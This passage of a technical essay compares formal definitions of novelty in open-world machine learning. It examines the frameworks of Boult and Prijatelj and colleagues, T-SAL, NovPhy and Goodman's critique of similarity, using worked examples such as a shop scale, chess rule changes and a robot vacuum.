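Two digits were enough to establish that the query is novel. The paper uses "sample complexity" for the number of observations needed and "identifying information" for the bits that verify or falsify a hypothesis.

After the first digit, 101 was the only known string that still matched, but the query could still have been novel. A learner that assumed its list was complete would have stopped there and answered 101. The algorithm can rule out a string after one mismatch, but it has to read the whole string to verify it.

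The paper's printed pseudocode gives the right answer for 110 but the wrong one for 010. It goes through the known strings in numerical order and stops when one exceeds the query, but it checks for this only when it moves to a new string. For 010, it moves from 000 to 011 at the second digit, and 011 matches the query so far. It doesn't repeat the check at the third digit, so it classifies 010 as known. The same error occurs with 100. Repeating the check after every digit would correct both errors.

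We can also run the test on parts of a string. Each digit of 110 appears in the same place in some known string, so no single digit is novel. But no known string begins with 11, ends with 10, or has 1 in the first place and 0 in the third. Only the combinations are novel, just as a chess position can be novel when all its pieces are familiar. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical as strings get longer, since a string of 30 digits has more than a billion of them.

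The order of reading matters too. Suppose two strings of length $L$ differ in $K$ places and the algorithm compares $n$ places at random. The chance that it misses every difference is

$$\binom{L-K}{n} \Big/ \binom{L}{n}$$

If two 100-digit strings differ in ten places, comparing ten digits misses every difference 33% of the time. If they differ in only one place, ten comparisons miss it 90% of the time. An encoding that puts the most distinctive digits first would reveal the difference sooner.

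### A fair coin with two thresholds

Most hypotheses about the world involve chance, so no single observation can rule them out. A fair coin, for example, can produce any sequence of heads and tails. Prijatelj and colleagues therefore use a threshold $p$ for accepting a hypothesis and a threshold $q$, no higher than $p$, for rejecting it. The thresholds define two versions of the typical set, which is the set of sequences that are about as improbable as we would expect if the hypothesis were true.

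Their example is a fair coin, with the parameters $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.6$. For one toss, the expected probability of the outcome is 0.5. An observation supports the hypothesis if its probability is between 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71. It counts against the hypothesis if its probability is below 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 or above 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83. If the probability falls between these ranges, the result is undetermined and the learner should collect more data.

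The paper is inconsistent about longer sequences. Its definition of sample complexity keeps the tolerance fixed regardless of the number of observations, but one of its proofs lets the tolerance grow with that number. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the fixed tolerance accepts that correct hypothesis after 100 tosses only if exactly 90 are heads, which happens 13% of the time. A growing tolerance, which the standard definition of the typical set uses, avoids this problem.

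Another difficulty is that a test based on a sequence's probability can never reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair. Under that hypothesis, every sequence of ten tosses has probability 1/1024, including ten heads in a row, so the probability is always exactly as expected.

The paper also describes a comparison between the hypothesis and the observed frequencies, which can. The hypothesis fails if

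$$D_{KL}(\Xi_t \,\|\, \hat{X}_t) > -\log_2 q$$

where $\Xi_t$ is the distribution of observed frequencies, $\hat{X}_t$ is the distribution under the hypothesis, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. With $q = 0.6$ the tolerance is 0.74 bits. Ten heads in a row give a divergence of 1 bit, so the fair coin fails. But a single toss also gives an observed frequency of 100% for one side, and a divergence of 1 bit. Prijatelj and colleagues therefore call for a "warm up" period before anyone relies on the comparison.

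They describe this comparison as equivalent to checking whether the sequence belongs to the typical set, but the fair coin shows that the two can disagree. The comparison is also lenient at these thresholds. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time diverges from a fair one by only 0.53 bits, which is within the tolerance of 0.74 bits. The tolerance does not shrink with more tosses, so in the long run the comparison rejects the fair-coin hypothesis only if one side comes up more than about 95.5% of the time.

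### When every hypothesis is wrong

An agent using Bayes' theorem can become almost certain of one hypothesis even if none in its set is adequate, so it cannot tell from the theorem alone that the set is misspecified.

Suppose the shop thinks it equally probable that potatoes make up 30% of items, as in October, or 60%, as in March. A new supplier then changes what customers buy, and 90 of the next 100 items are potatoes. The March hypothesis is then over $10^{24}$ times as probable as the October one, although both are wrong.

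Prijatelj and colleagues add a second step to catch this. Once a hypothesis has reached the acceptance threshold, the learner checks whether the observations are typical of it. If they are typical of none of the known hypotheses, the learner concludes that an unknown process produced them. In the shop example, the observed frequencies diverge from the March hypothesis by 0.33 bits and from the October hypothesis by 1.15 bits. With $q = 0.9$ the tolerance is 0.15 bits, so both hypotheses fail the check and the learner detects that its hypothesis set is misspecified.

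The result depends heavily on $q$. At $q = 0.6$, the March hypothesis would pass, and no observed share of potatoes could make both hypotheses fail, because the March hypothesis fails only below about 12% and the October hypothesis only above about 79%. A conventional statistical test would detect the new supplier, since 90 potatoes is six standard deviations above the 60 that the March hypothesis predicts.

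The paper refers to falsifying a hypothesis "with probability $q$", but the threshold is not an error rate. Suppose potatoes really make up 60% of items and $q$ is 0.9. The comparison would wrongly reject the March hypothesis 16% of the time after five items and almost never after 100. To get a particular false alarm rate, a shop would have to calculate the tolerance for each sample size.

Failed hypotheses can still show where to look for a better one. The new supplier's sample is more probable under the March hypothesis than a typical March sample would be. According to Prijatelj and colleagues, this means the hypothesis puts the outcomes in the right order of probability but makes their probabilities too similar. It makes potatoes more common than everything else together, but not by enough. The sample is less probable than expected under the October hypothesis, which has the order wrong.

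### The main theorems and their assumptions

The paper proves results for strings that a learner observes directly and for random processes that it can only infer. Some of the results for random processes assume that the process is stationary, meaning its probabilities do not change over time, and ergodic, meaning a single long run is enough to reveal them.

| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
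| A program can always decide whether a string is known or novel if and only if the known set is computable | The learner observes the string itself, and something marks its end |
| A learner can rule out an endless string after finitely many digits but can never verify one | As above, without an end |
| A learner almost surely identifies a random process in the limit, but finitely many observations never bring certainty | The set contains the true process, and every hypothesis predicts different observations |
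| The number of observations until a hypothesis reaches probability $p$ has finite moments, which determine its distribution | The set is finite and contains the true process, no hypothesis starts at $p$ or above, and observations are independent draws from one distribution |
| The same is true of the number of observations until every hypothesis fails | The set is finite and excludes the true process, which is fixed, stationary and ergodic, and $q$ is above zero |

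The first result is that, for some known sets, no detector can recognise every novel item. Suppose the known set consists of every computer program that eventually stops. We can confirm that a program belongs to this set by running it until it stops. But the novel programs are those that run for ever, and Alan Turing's work on computability implies that no general procedure can recognise all of them.

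The moments in the last two results are the average of the number of observations, the average of its square, and so on. Prijatelj and colleagues contrast their approach with a standard bound that depends on the number of hypotheses but not on how similar they are. Similar hypotheses take many more observations to tell apart. If the true share of potatoes is 60%, each item provides an average of 0.28 bits of evidence against a share of 30%. Starting from even odds, a learner needs 4.25 bits to become 95% sure, which takes about 15 items. If the alternative were 55%, it would need about 580 items.

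The proof about reaching $p$ relies on the claim that moments determine a distribution whenever they are all finite, which is not true in general. The log-normal distribution, for example, has finite moments but shares them with other distributions. The conclusion still holds for a finite set of distinguishable hypotheses, because the chance of remaining undecided falls exponentially as observations accumulate.

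The theorem about rejecting every hypothesis needs a stronger assumption. Suppose the only hypothesis is that a coin is fair, but the coin actually lands heads 90% of the time. The test based on typical sets never rejects this hypothesis for any $q$ below 1, so the number of observations needed is infinite. The theorem can hold only if the true process differs from every hypothesis by more than the test's tolerance.

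### Acting agents and changing rules

Prijatelj and colleagues focus on a predictor whose internal state and outputs do not affect what it observes. Their framework can represent an acting agent as linked components, but their theorems do not cover that case. A robot vacuum cleaner chooses where to drive, and if it avoids the waxed room, it will never collect the observations that would rule out its old model of the floor. Acting can also speed up identification. A chess player who suspects that rooks have changed can try moving her own rook diagonally instead of waiting for her opponent to move one.

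Stationarity excludes a process whose rules change while the learner observes it. Suppose the shop weighs 1,000 items with 30% potatoes and then 100 with 60%. The overall share is 32.7%, which diverges from the October hypothesis by only 0.0025 bits. The last 100 items alone diverge by 0.28 bits. Examining only recent items would make the change easier to detect, but the paper's theorems don't help in choosing how many to include.

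Deterministic rules are easier to handle. If every known hypothesis has rooks moving in straight lines, a rook's first diagonal move rules them all out, whenever it occurs. For random processes, Prijatelj and colleagues consider a related case, where one run is not enough to reveal the whole process. They suggest that a learner that can observe many independent runs can treat each run as a single observation. An examiner who repeats a game hundreds of times with the same change at move 20 could do this too, but an agent partway through its first such game could not.

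The 2025 definitions do not use regret. The task can affect them only through the choice of states and of the dissimilarity function, which may ignore irrelevant changes. If the robot's model includes both wall colour and grip, new paint and wax can both falsify it, and the test does not distinguish the one that harms the cleaning. To define a managed or a nuisance novelty, a researcher would have to assign a loss to the agent's actions and so reintroduce regret.

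The first version of the paper dates from January 2025. A later revision, which cites web pages visited in April 2026, adds detection of a misspecified hypothesis set to the abstract. It reports no experiments but says a simulated example will follow after publication.

The revision also doesn't explain how a learner should construct a new hypothesis about a random process after rejecting all the ones it has. Prijatelj and colleagues leave that problem for future work. It doesn't arise with strings, because the learner can add the novel string to the known set. The shop would know that neither of its hypotheses was adequate, but it would still have to work out that it had a new supplier.

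## Can the framework express the rival definitions?

Boult and colleagues wanted their 2021 framework to cover the full range of earlier definitions, from statistical novelty detection and open set recognition to Langley's transformations. We can test whether it does by looking for a world space, a perceptual operator, a dissimilarity function and a threshold that reproduce each rival definition. The table gives one translation for each of six definitions, and each translation is a separate theory in the framework's terms.

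| Definition | World state | Observation | Dissimilarity of the current state from a recorded one | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown class | An item and its class | A photograph | 0 if the classes match, 1 if they differ | ½ |
| Low density | An item | A photograph or measurement | $1/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the current item's density under the training distribution | $1/(1+\lambda)$ |
| Shifted sample | The last 50 items and the class frequencies behind them | The last 50 photographs | Difference between the share of potatoes in the current sample and in the whole record | 0.2 |
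| Environment transformation | The current situation and the rules | The situation | 0 if the rules match, 1 if they differ | ½ |
| Surprise | An item | A photograph | Surprisal of the current item for a learner trained on the record | 10 bits |
| Unawareness | Everything the evaluator can describe | What the agent senses | 0 if the agent's model can represent the current state, 1 if it cannot | ½ |

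Only the functions for classes and for transformations compare the current state with a recorded one. The other four give the current state the same score whichever recorded state we pair it with, so taking the minimum over the record changes nothing. The framework permits this because it allows dissimilarity functions to depend on the whole record and to be statistical or information-theoretic measures.

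### Classes and densities

Unknown classes are the easiest to express in the framework. The first dragon fruit is a world novelty because it has a dissimilarity of 1 from every apple, pear and potato in the record, but the next potato is not, because it has a dissimilarity of 0 from an earlier potato.

The photograph does not contain the class, so observation novelty needs its own function. If we use the distance between the photographs' features and set the threshold at $r$, the observation novelties are exactly the points in open space as Bendale and Boult define it. A celeriac that looks like a potato is then a world novelty but not an observation novelty.

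This translation has no counterpart for open space risk, which is a property of a classifier, not of any single input. It also mishandles known unknowns, such as the hands and shopping bags that the scale learned to reject. These are part of the scale's experience, so a shopping bag would count as familiar unless the researcher left shopping bags out of the record.

The function also assumes that each input has one class. AlShami and colleagues describe a scheme that sorts human activities by complexity and duration into six categories, from gestures such as hand waving to events with a social meaning. A video of a guest waving at a wedding could belong to both a known class of gesture and an unknown class of event.

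The low-density definition also translates, but it can make identical parcels dissimilar. At the depot, the threshold that flags 5% of parcels is a density of about 0.45, which becomes a dissimilarity of 0.69. A parcel with sides of 10 centimetres has a density of 0.2 and a dissimilarity of 1/1.2, or 0.83, so it counts as novel. But its dissimilarity from an identical parcel that the depot handled yesterday is also 0.83. This is odd because Boult and colleagues describe dissimilarity as a generalisation of distance, and the distance between identical parcels would be zero.

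We could instead measure novelty by the distance to the nearest recorded parcel, which tends to be large where the density is low. But one small parcel in the record would then make all later ones like it familiar, whereas under the density definition small parcels stay novel as long as they are rare.

### Samples and rules

A change in class frequencies is a property of a sample, so the world state has to hold more than one item. Boult and colleagues allow the world state to include the probabilities of various items, and write that a change in those probabilities can then be a world novelty even if no new objects appear. An oracle that knows the frequencies can therefore call the first March potato novel, because the share of potatoes has risen from 30% to 60%. The photograph of that potato doesn't show this change, so the novelty is imperceptible until an observation covers many items.

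Even with 50 photographs per observation, comparing the current sample with recorded samples one at a time works badly. At 2,000 items a day, October's record contains 1,240 samples of 50, and by chance about three of them have 25 potatoes or more. A March sample with 30 potatoes differs from one of these by 0.1 or less, which is under the threshold of 0.2. A longer record contains more extreme samples, which makes a shift even harder to detect. Comparing the March sample with the whole record, as in the table, avoids this problem and gives a difference of 0.3.

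The translation stretches the idea of a world state, because the 60% figure summarises what customers would buy over many days, not anything in the shop on a March morning. An evaluator who is not an oracle has to estimate it from the same kind of sample that the scale receives.

The world state also has to include the rules. In CartPole, it already includes numbers for gravity and the force of a push. This is enough when a new rule only changes a number in an old formula, but none of the state's numbers corresponds to the gravitational jump. Molineaux and colleagues had to add a clock, a process and an event to describe it. To cover such changes, the world state would need a full description of the rules, and the transition function would become a general program that reads and applies them.

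The translation also changes how long a novelty lasts. Molineaux and colleagues define novelty as a time-independent difference between two environments, and they note that novelty in the 2021 framework occurs at a particular moment. Suppose rooks start to move like bishops at move 20, but no rook moves until move 30. At move 20, the rules differ from those in every recorded state, so the state is a world novelty. At move 21, the record already contains a state with the new rules, so the smallest dissimilarity is zero and the world novelty is over before any rook has moved.

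When a rook finally moves diagonally at move 30, a player who compares successive positions has an observation novelty without a world novelty. The framework classifies this as a faux novelty, even though the rules have changed. Freezing the record at move 19 or using a world dissimilarity that also compares moves would avoid this mistake. But the 2021 definitions let the record run up to the previous step, so a researcher would have to make one of these changes.

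This translation also makes it harder for examiners to compare agents on the same novelty. A waxed floor may be novel to one robot but not to another that has cleaned a ballroom. Molineaux and colleagues argue that, under a definition based on experience, two agents can face the same novelty only if their earlier experiences were identical. Their own definition allows the comparison because it leaves out the agents' experience.

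Boult and colleagues think that theories that construct novelties are incomplete, because any set of worlds and transformations that someone can enumerate is itself a closed world. But they accept that such a theory can be consistent with their framework.

### Expectations and missing possibilities

Surprise depends on the learner. Two learners with the same record can expect different things because they started with different beliefs or have forgotten different events. The framework's dissimilarity functions depend on the task and the record but not on the learner, so the translation in the table has to use a function specific to one learner.

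Agent novelty suits definitions based on surprise better, because the agent's internal state can include its beliefs. A designer can program the agent to calculate Shannon or Bayesian surprise and enter a "novel" state when the result exceeds a threshold. This reproduces the definition, except that it reduces the degree of surprise to a yes or no. But the surprise measure alone determines what counts as novel, because agent novelty is whatever the agent is programmed to treat as new.

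Expected events also get a misleading label if surprise defines agent novelty. In the example from Xu and colleagues, someone whose fridge has gone for repair sees the kitchen in a new state but isn't surprised. The missing fridge would then be labelled an ignored novelty, even though its owner knew it would be gone and noticed its absence.

The framework expresses unawareness well if the evaluator is aware of what the agent is not. In the waxed floor example, the evaluator's world space has a number for grip, but nothing in the robot's internal states corresponds to it. An observation that the program cannot match to any internal state is an agent novelty. The program might also end up in an internal state that nobody expected, and Boult and colleagues give a crash as an example.

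However, the robot is unaware of wax even in a house where nobody has ever waxed a floor. The framework's conditions apply only to states that occur, so they cannot describe this unawareness. They also do not cover how an owner should revise her probabilities when a neighbour mentions wax, which is the subject of reverse Bayesianism.

The translation fails if the evaluator is unaware too. A world state is a list of numbers, and each number measures something that a researcher thought to include. Two states that differ only in some other respect are the same point in the world space, so their dissimilarity is zero. The world space can contain infinitely many states and still be closed to differences that nobody thought to measure, much like the sets of transformations that Boult and colleagues criticise. They warn researchers to be careful about defining in advance what matters to a task,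 because novel states may affect it unpredictably, but a researcher who heeds this warning still does not know which number to add.

The 2025 generalisation by Prijatelj and colleagues removes some of these difficulties, because a researcher can choose any known set. For the low-density definition, the known set can be all inputs with a density above $\lambda$, so no item has to be dissimilar from its double. Items, samples and rules can also have separate components instead of sharing one world state.

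Prijatelj and colleagues also distinguish undetermined statements from undefined ones. A statement is undetermined if more information could settle whether it is true, and undefined if no description would give it a meaning. "The floor is waxed" is undetermined for an owner who is on her way home to look, and undefined for a robot with no concept of wax. The distinction describes the robot's condition accurately but does not give it the concept of wax.

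### Seven cases

The next table applies the six definitions to seven cases. We assume that the scale's model covers its known classes and their frequencies, that the chess program's model includes only straight moves for rooks, and that the robot's model does not include camera faults. We apply density to one photograph, position or reading at a time, and use "transformation" to mean a change that T-SAL can describe.

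| Case | Unknown class | Low density | Shifted sample | Transformation | Surprise | Unawareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen class: the first dragon fruit | yes | usually | if more follow | yes | yes | yes |
| Known class in an unseen style: an apple under the yellow lamp | no | usually | if the lamp stays | if the description includes light | yes | no |
| Changed class frequencies: potatoes in March | no | no | yes | yes | hardly | no |
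| Rule change with visible effects: a rook moves diagonally | no | no | if it recurs | yes | yes | yes |
| Rule change with no effects so far: no rook has moved yet | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sensor fault: the phantom obstacle | no | if such readings are rare | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rare event the model allows: a giant potato, one item in 10,000 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The definitions come closest to agreement on the dragon fruit. They disagree about the other cases because they define novelty relative to different things.

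An unknown class is new relative to a list of labels. The yellow light, the frequencies, the rules and the camera fault don't require a new label, so none of them counts as an unknown class.

Definitions based on density or surprise depend on probabilities, so they count the giant potato as novel. Its surprisal is 13.3 bits. The dragon fruit would have the same surprisal if a learner reserved a probability of one in 10,000 for all unseen kinds of fruit together, and the two could not be told apart by surprisal alone. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of work on open world recognition, states the distinction as "uncertain is not unknown" and adds that unknown inputs need not appear uncertain to a learning system. It therefore argues that neither rejecting uncertain inputs nor adding a "garbage" class is enough.

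The low-density and shifted-sample definitions both rely on the training distribution, but they disagree about both kinds of potato. An ordinary March potato has a surprisal of only 1.7 bits under October's frequencies, so the low-density definition does not count it as novel, and the change is detectable only in a sample. A giant potato is improbable by itself, so the low-density definition counts it as novel, but one among 50 items is weak evidence that the distribution has changed.

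Before any rook has moved, the data show no sign of the new rule. The change is still a novelty under the transformation definition, which compares descriptions of the environment. Molineaux and colleagues stress that novelty in their sense can exist without any change to the observations or the state space. If an examiner measures how long an agent takes to report the change, that time will therefore include a period when the agent had no evidence of it. Unawareness depends on what the agent's model can represent, so the chess program was unaware of diagonal rook moves even before the rules changed.

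The transformation column omits the sensor fault because T-SAL does not cover observation. Surprise is relative to expected observations, so a false reading can be as surprising as a real obstacle.

### What later researchers had to add

In their 2022 study of activity recognition, Prijatelj and colleagues applied the framework to new classes of video, a case it should handle easily, but they still had to extend it. The 2021 framework has one record, of world states, and one transition function. They gave the world, the observations and the recognition program each a separate record and transition function. If the record of observations has limited storage, a forgotten observation counts as novel when it returns, although an evaluator with a full record would recognize it.

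Prijatelj and colleagues also needed a rule for deciding which classes match. Their test combines three editions of Kinetics, a collection of labelled YouTube videos. It starts with 409 activities and adds 309 more in ten steps. Some classes disappeared, changed names or split into several between editions, so the same video could have different labels. The researchers gave each video its most recent label. Even a dissimilarity function with only the values 0 and 1 therefore depends on the researcher's choice of labelling convention, which the framework does not specify.

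A class can also be new to the program but not to the evaluator. After the first video of someone blow-drying hair, the activity is no longer new to an evaluator who keeps a record of everything shown, but it remains new to the program until the program receives a label for it. Prijatelj and colleagues call these standards "novel-to-evaluator" and "novel-to-predictor", and use the second in most of their experiments.

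The program can request labels by listing videos in order of priority, and the evaluator then provides labels for none, half or all of them. If the evaluator provides no labels, blow-drying remains novel to the predictor no matter how many blow-drying videos the program has seen. Agent novelty in the 2021 framework instead depends on what the program itself registers as new.

The 2021 conditions also do not measure how long a program takes to notice a novelty. Prijatelj and colleagues add a reaction time for each batch of videos:

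$$\frac{2}{\dfrac{z+1-a}{d-a} + \dfrac{r}{m}}$$

Here $a$ is the position of the first novel video, $d$ the position at which the program first detects novelty, and $z$ the last position in the batch. The batch contains $r$ novel videos, and $m$ of them have appeared by the time of detection. Suppose a batch has positions 0 to 99 and 20 novel videos. The first is at position 20, and the program detects novelty at position 40, by which time 10 novel videos have appeared. A quarter of the videos from position 20 onwards have then gone by undetected, along with half of the novel ones. The formula gives the harmonic mean of these fractions, 1/3.

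A program may correctly report a novelty that its sensors cannot detect, through a lucky guess or knowledge its designers built in. The 2021 chart labels this case only "imperceptible". Prijatelj and colleagues call it an unverifiable novelty, because the program cannot confirm it from its observations. Their experiments did not use the framework's measure of observation regret, which would have required further information about how the cameras recorded the activities.

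Doctor and colleagues say that neither Langley's framework nor the 2021 one includes a way to assess how complex a domain is, although they expect complexity to affect how hard it is to detect a novelty, characterise it and adapt to it. They therefore propose a separate measure of complexity, only part of which depends on the agent.

Test designers can also choose not to use the framework. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the definitions of SAIL-ON, Langley, Molineaux and Dannenhauer, and Boult and colleagues side by side, then bases its tests on the SAIL-ON hierarchy. The tests use Angry Birds, a video game in which the player fires birds at pigs with a slingshot. They apply eight novelties, covering all eight levels of the hierarchy, to five physical scenarios, such as rolling and sliding, for a total of 40 novel task templates.

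Gamage and colleagues add two requirements to the hierarchy. No solution to a novel task may avoid the effects of the novelty, and the sequence of physical interactions that solves the task must differ from the one that solved the normal task. In one of their examples, a bowling lane becomes slippery. The ball has to roll along the lane to reach the pins, so the player has to adapt to the new surface.

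The 2021 framework can express part of this. An agent has regret if it repeats a solution that no longer works, so the requirements exclude managed novelties for that agent. But the requirements apply to every action that would solve the task, whereas regret compares the agent's action with the best one. Gamage and colleagues acknowledge that their tests make detection trivial, because an agent only has to check whether its old solution has stopped working. They suggest separate detection trials in which the same solution works before and after the change.

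## Is the framework specific enough to count as a theory?

The 2021 framework can express so many rival definitions because researchers can choose almost any dissimilarity function. But if every definition fits, the framework may give no reason to prefer one to another.

### Any unrecorded states can count as novel

Take any set $A$ of world states that are not in the record. Some dissimilarity function makes exactly those states novel. To prove this, set the threshold at 1.5 and let

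$$D(w, \check{w}) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the two states are identical} \\ 2 & \text{if they differ and at least one is in } A \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The dissimilarity from every recorded state is 2 for a state in $A$ and at most 1 for any other state, so the novel states are exactly those in $A$.

This function is a metric (a true distance in the mathematical sense), so requiring one would not help. The proof is even shorter in the 2025 generalisation by Prijatelj and colleagues, because a researcher can choose everything outside $A$ as the known set.

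For example, the robot vacuum cleaner's record contained floors with a grip of 80, 75 and 82. Let $A$ contain every state in which the grip is a prime number. Then a floor with a grip of 79 is novel, but the waxed floor, with a grip of 30, is not. If identical states must have a dissimilarity of zero, the framework's definitions rule out only exact repetitions of recorded states as world novelties.

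An examiner could misuse this freedom by choosing the function after a test. She could let $A$ be the unrecorded states that the agent had reported as novel. The agent would then appear to have made no mistakes, unless it had reported an exact repetition as novel.

For Boult and colleagues, each choice of functions gives a different theory of novelty, and the framework's benefit is that researchers have to state their choices. They do not claim that the framework alone settles what is novel. On this view, the prime-number rule is a theory of novelty, but a bad one, and stating it makes its faults easy to see. In CartPole, they rejected the ordinary distance between worlds, partly because it depended on the choice of units. Their reasons came from the physics of the cart and the purpose of the comparison, not from the framework's definitions.

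*Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* suggests a standard for judging whether this is enough. It observes that scientific theories nearly always place qualitative constraints on their subject, but can't be tested directly without more specific assumptions. Dalton's atomic theory, for instance, needs claims about which atoms make up particular molecules. The framework needs such additions too, but even without them, atomic theory rules out chemical reactions that turn one element into another, while the framework rules out almost nothing. By this standard, the framework is a language for stating theories rather than a theory itself.

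Such a language can still impose some constraints. The axioms of probability prevent a forecaster from giving 70% to rain and 50% to no rain, even though they don't determine how likely rain is. The framework has few rules of this kind, so its users have to supply most of the constraints themselves. For example, its predictions about which novelties will be difficult are testable only if researchers fix the functions before they see the results.

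### Similarity requires a choice of properties

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (2020) argues in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (a French translation of his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity") that we can't say how different two states really are until we say which properties matter. If he is right, requiring dissimilarity to reflect real differences would not by itself exclude the prime-number rule.

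Goodman shows that we can't measure similarity by counting shared properties if we treat a property as the set of things that have it. Counting seems natural because any two things share some property and no two things share all of them. But suppose the robot cleans the same room on three days, and the owner waxes the floor before the third. The three floors form seven non-empty sets, so there are seven properties. Any two of the floors share exactly two of these, so the count doesn't distinguish the waxed floor from the others.

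| Property | Monday's floor, dry | Tuesday's floor, dry | Wednesday's floor, waxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned on Monday | yes | no | no |
| Cleaned on Tuesday | no | yes | no |
| Cleaned on Wednesday | no | no | yes |
| Dry | yes | yes | no |
| Not cleaned on Tuesday | yes | no | yes |
| Not cleaned on Monday | no | yes | yes |
| A floor | yes | yes | yes |

Monday's and Tuesday's floors share two properties, being dry and being a floor. Monday's and Wednesday's also share two, being a floor and not being Tuesday's. If every nonempty set of objects counts as a property, any two of $n$ objects share $2^{n-2}$ of the $2^n - 1$ properties, because a set that contains both can include or leave out each of the others. With ten floors, every pair would share 256 of the 1,023 properties.

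Satosi Watanabe made the same point about descriptions in the 1960s with his ugly duckling theorem. If we count every property we can build from a finite list of features with "and", "or" and "not", an ugly duckling shares as many properties with a swan as two different swans share with each other.

Most people would reply that "not cleaned on Tuesday" should barely count. If we count dryness five times and every other property once, Monday's and Tuesday's floors score 6, while Monday's and Wednesday's score only 2. But someone has to decide that dryness counts five times. Goodman's objection to weighting properties by importance is that importance depends on who is comparing the things and why. At an airport, a passer-by may notice the luggage's shape and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about its destination.

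This does not make similarity useless. The psychologist Amos Tversky, whom Boult and colleagues cite when they explain why they avoid the word "distance", proposed a precise formula in 1977. If $F_a$ and $F_b$ are the features of objects $a$ and $b$, their similarity is

$$\theta f(F_a \cap F_b) - \alpha f(F_a \setminus F_b) - \beta f(F_b \setminus F_a)$$

The first term raises the similarity score for shared features, and the other two lower it for features that only one object has. The function $f$ measures how much the features stand out. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, $a$ can be more similar to $b$ than $b$ is to $a$, and people's similarity judgements are sometimes asymmetric in this way. But a researcher must supply the features, the function $f$ and the three weights before the formula gives a number.

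Collecting people's judgements of similarity may not be enough to work out the relevant properties. A definition of unknown classes needs to start from known ones, and judgements about pairs don't always reveal which things belong to a common class. Goodman gives the example of three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair has a colour in common, but no colour appears on all three.

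Goodman makes a related point about patterns. Some curve always passes through all the earlier measurements and any new one. If the robot takes 10, 20 and 30 minutes to do three rooms and 70 to do a fourth, the fourth time is off the straight line through the first three, but all four times fit the formula $10n + 5(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$, where $n$ is the number of the room. Whether the fourth time is a surprise depends on which formulas we were willing to consider.

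Once we name the relevant property, we may no longer need to mention similarity. "These two floors are similar in being dry" just means that both are dry. Likewise, when the framework expresses unknown classes with a function that compares labels, "dissimilar from every recorded item" means only that no recorded item had the new item's label, so the function adds nothing to the choice of labels.

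### What a task can settle

A task can supply some of the missing choices. Suppose we count two states as dissimilar to the extent that the best action in the first causes avoidable losses in the second:

$$D(w, \check{w}) = \ell(\check{w}, a^*_w) - \ell(\check{w}, a^*_{\check{w}})$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $a^*_w$ is the best action in state $w$. This is close to the regret that Boult and colleagues measure when they move an agent from one CartPole world to another. The dissimilarity between a dry floor, where driving normally is best, and the waxed one is 0.4, which equals the robot's world regret for driving normally on the wax. The best way to drive is the same on floors with a grip of 79 and 80, so their dissimilarity is zero and the prime-number rule fails.

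With this function, however, something is novel only if it makes an old action worse than the best new one. The new paint on the walls would no longer count as a novelty, even one that the robot manages. A wind too strong for any push would not count either, since no action would reduce the loss. If the robot has several aims, such as cleaning quickly and quietly, someone still has to decide how much each one matters.

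The function also requires the loss in the new state, which may be unknown until an agent has acted there. Boult and colleagues accept that we cannot know the risk of an unknown item until it becomes known, and they assign regret only after the fact. Suppose the robot's distance sensor relies on reflected infrared light, and the owner paints the walls black. The paint absorbs the infrared, and the robot runs into the walls. The examiner had left colour out of the dissimilarity function because no earlier colour affected the cleaning. She can add infrared reflection to the world state and call the paint novel in retrospect, but the task gave her no reason to do so beforehand. If she had included every measurable difference, nearly every morning in the house would have counted as novel.

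The task may also change in response to the novelty. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* imagines a drone that can no longer complete its mission because its rotors are damaged, and asks whether it should change what it values, much as an Olympic runner with a bad knee might take up golf or train younger athletes. If the drone changes its values, its losses change too, and so do the dissimilarities that depend on them.

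### Is a theory that generates novelties incomplete?

Boult and colleagues consider it an advantage that their framework tests for novelties without generating them. They argue that any theory that generates novelties must be incomplete, because its worlds, states and any enumerable set of transformations between them form a closed world by definition. A set is enumerable if its members can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. Boult and colleagues direct this argument at Langley's account, which proposed no specific formalism and so had not fixed any such set.

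T-SAL, the language that Molineaux and colleagues designed for describing changes to environments, defines a specific set of possible changes. Its sequences of transformations can be any length and can add new types, quantities and events. It can also describe environments in which new objects appear without limit. Molineaux and colleagues therefore say that it provides infinitely many novelties without experts having to design each one.

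An infinite list can still leave things out, just as the list of even numbers leaves out 3. T-SAL leaves out changes in what an agent can observe, a gap that Molineaux and colleagues hope future work will fill.

But a list that can be written out in order can still be complete. For example, all possible computer programs can be listed from shortest to longest. That list would include every environment that a computer can simulate, and therefore every change that a tester could program into CartPole. A generative theory based on this list would be complete for simulated tests.

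The list would be closed in the sense that its contents are fixed. Muhammad and colleagues use "closed" to mean that designers know the relevant concepts in advance and can build for them. The list would not be closed in that sense, because nobody could prepare an agent for every program on it. Boult and colleagues need this second sense to show that a generated novelty cannot really be new to an agent.

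The argument is stronger for real environments, which may differ in ways that no existing description covers. But it also applies to the 2021 framework, which fixes its world space in advance. CartPole's world state is a list of 16 numbers, one of which is a horizontal force with a default value of zero. Boult and colleagues can describe a wind only because that force is on the list. If they had left it out, a calm world and a windy one with the same gravity, masses and lengths would have been the same point in the world space. The transition function would have predicted the same next state for both, so their dissimilarity would have been zero. A function that compared successive positions might have shown that the cart was moving strangely, but no number on the list would have represented the cause.

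The dissimilarity function doesn't account for a force that isn't listed, just as the equation of a circle, $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, doesn't account for height. In three dimensions, the equation describes a cylinder because it doesn't restrict how far a point can be above or below the page.

Testing for novelty has an advantage where the space is rich enough. Every digital photograph is a list of pixel values, so a space of photographs includes pictures of dragon fruit even if nobody who built the scale had heard of the fruit. CartPole's 16 numbers are much more restrictive. They cannot describe the gravitational jump, for example, which T-SAL can. How much a theory leaves out therefore depends more on its space or language than on whether it generates novelties.

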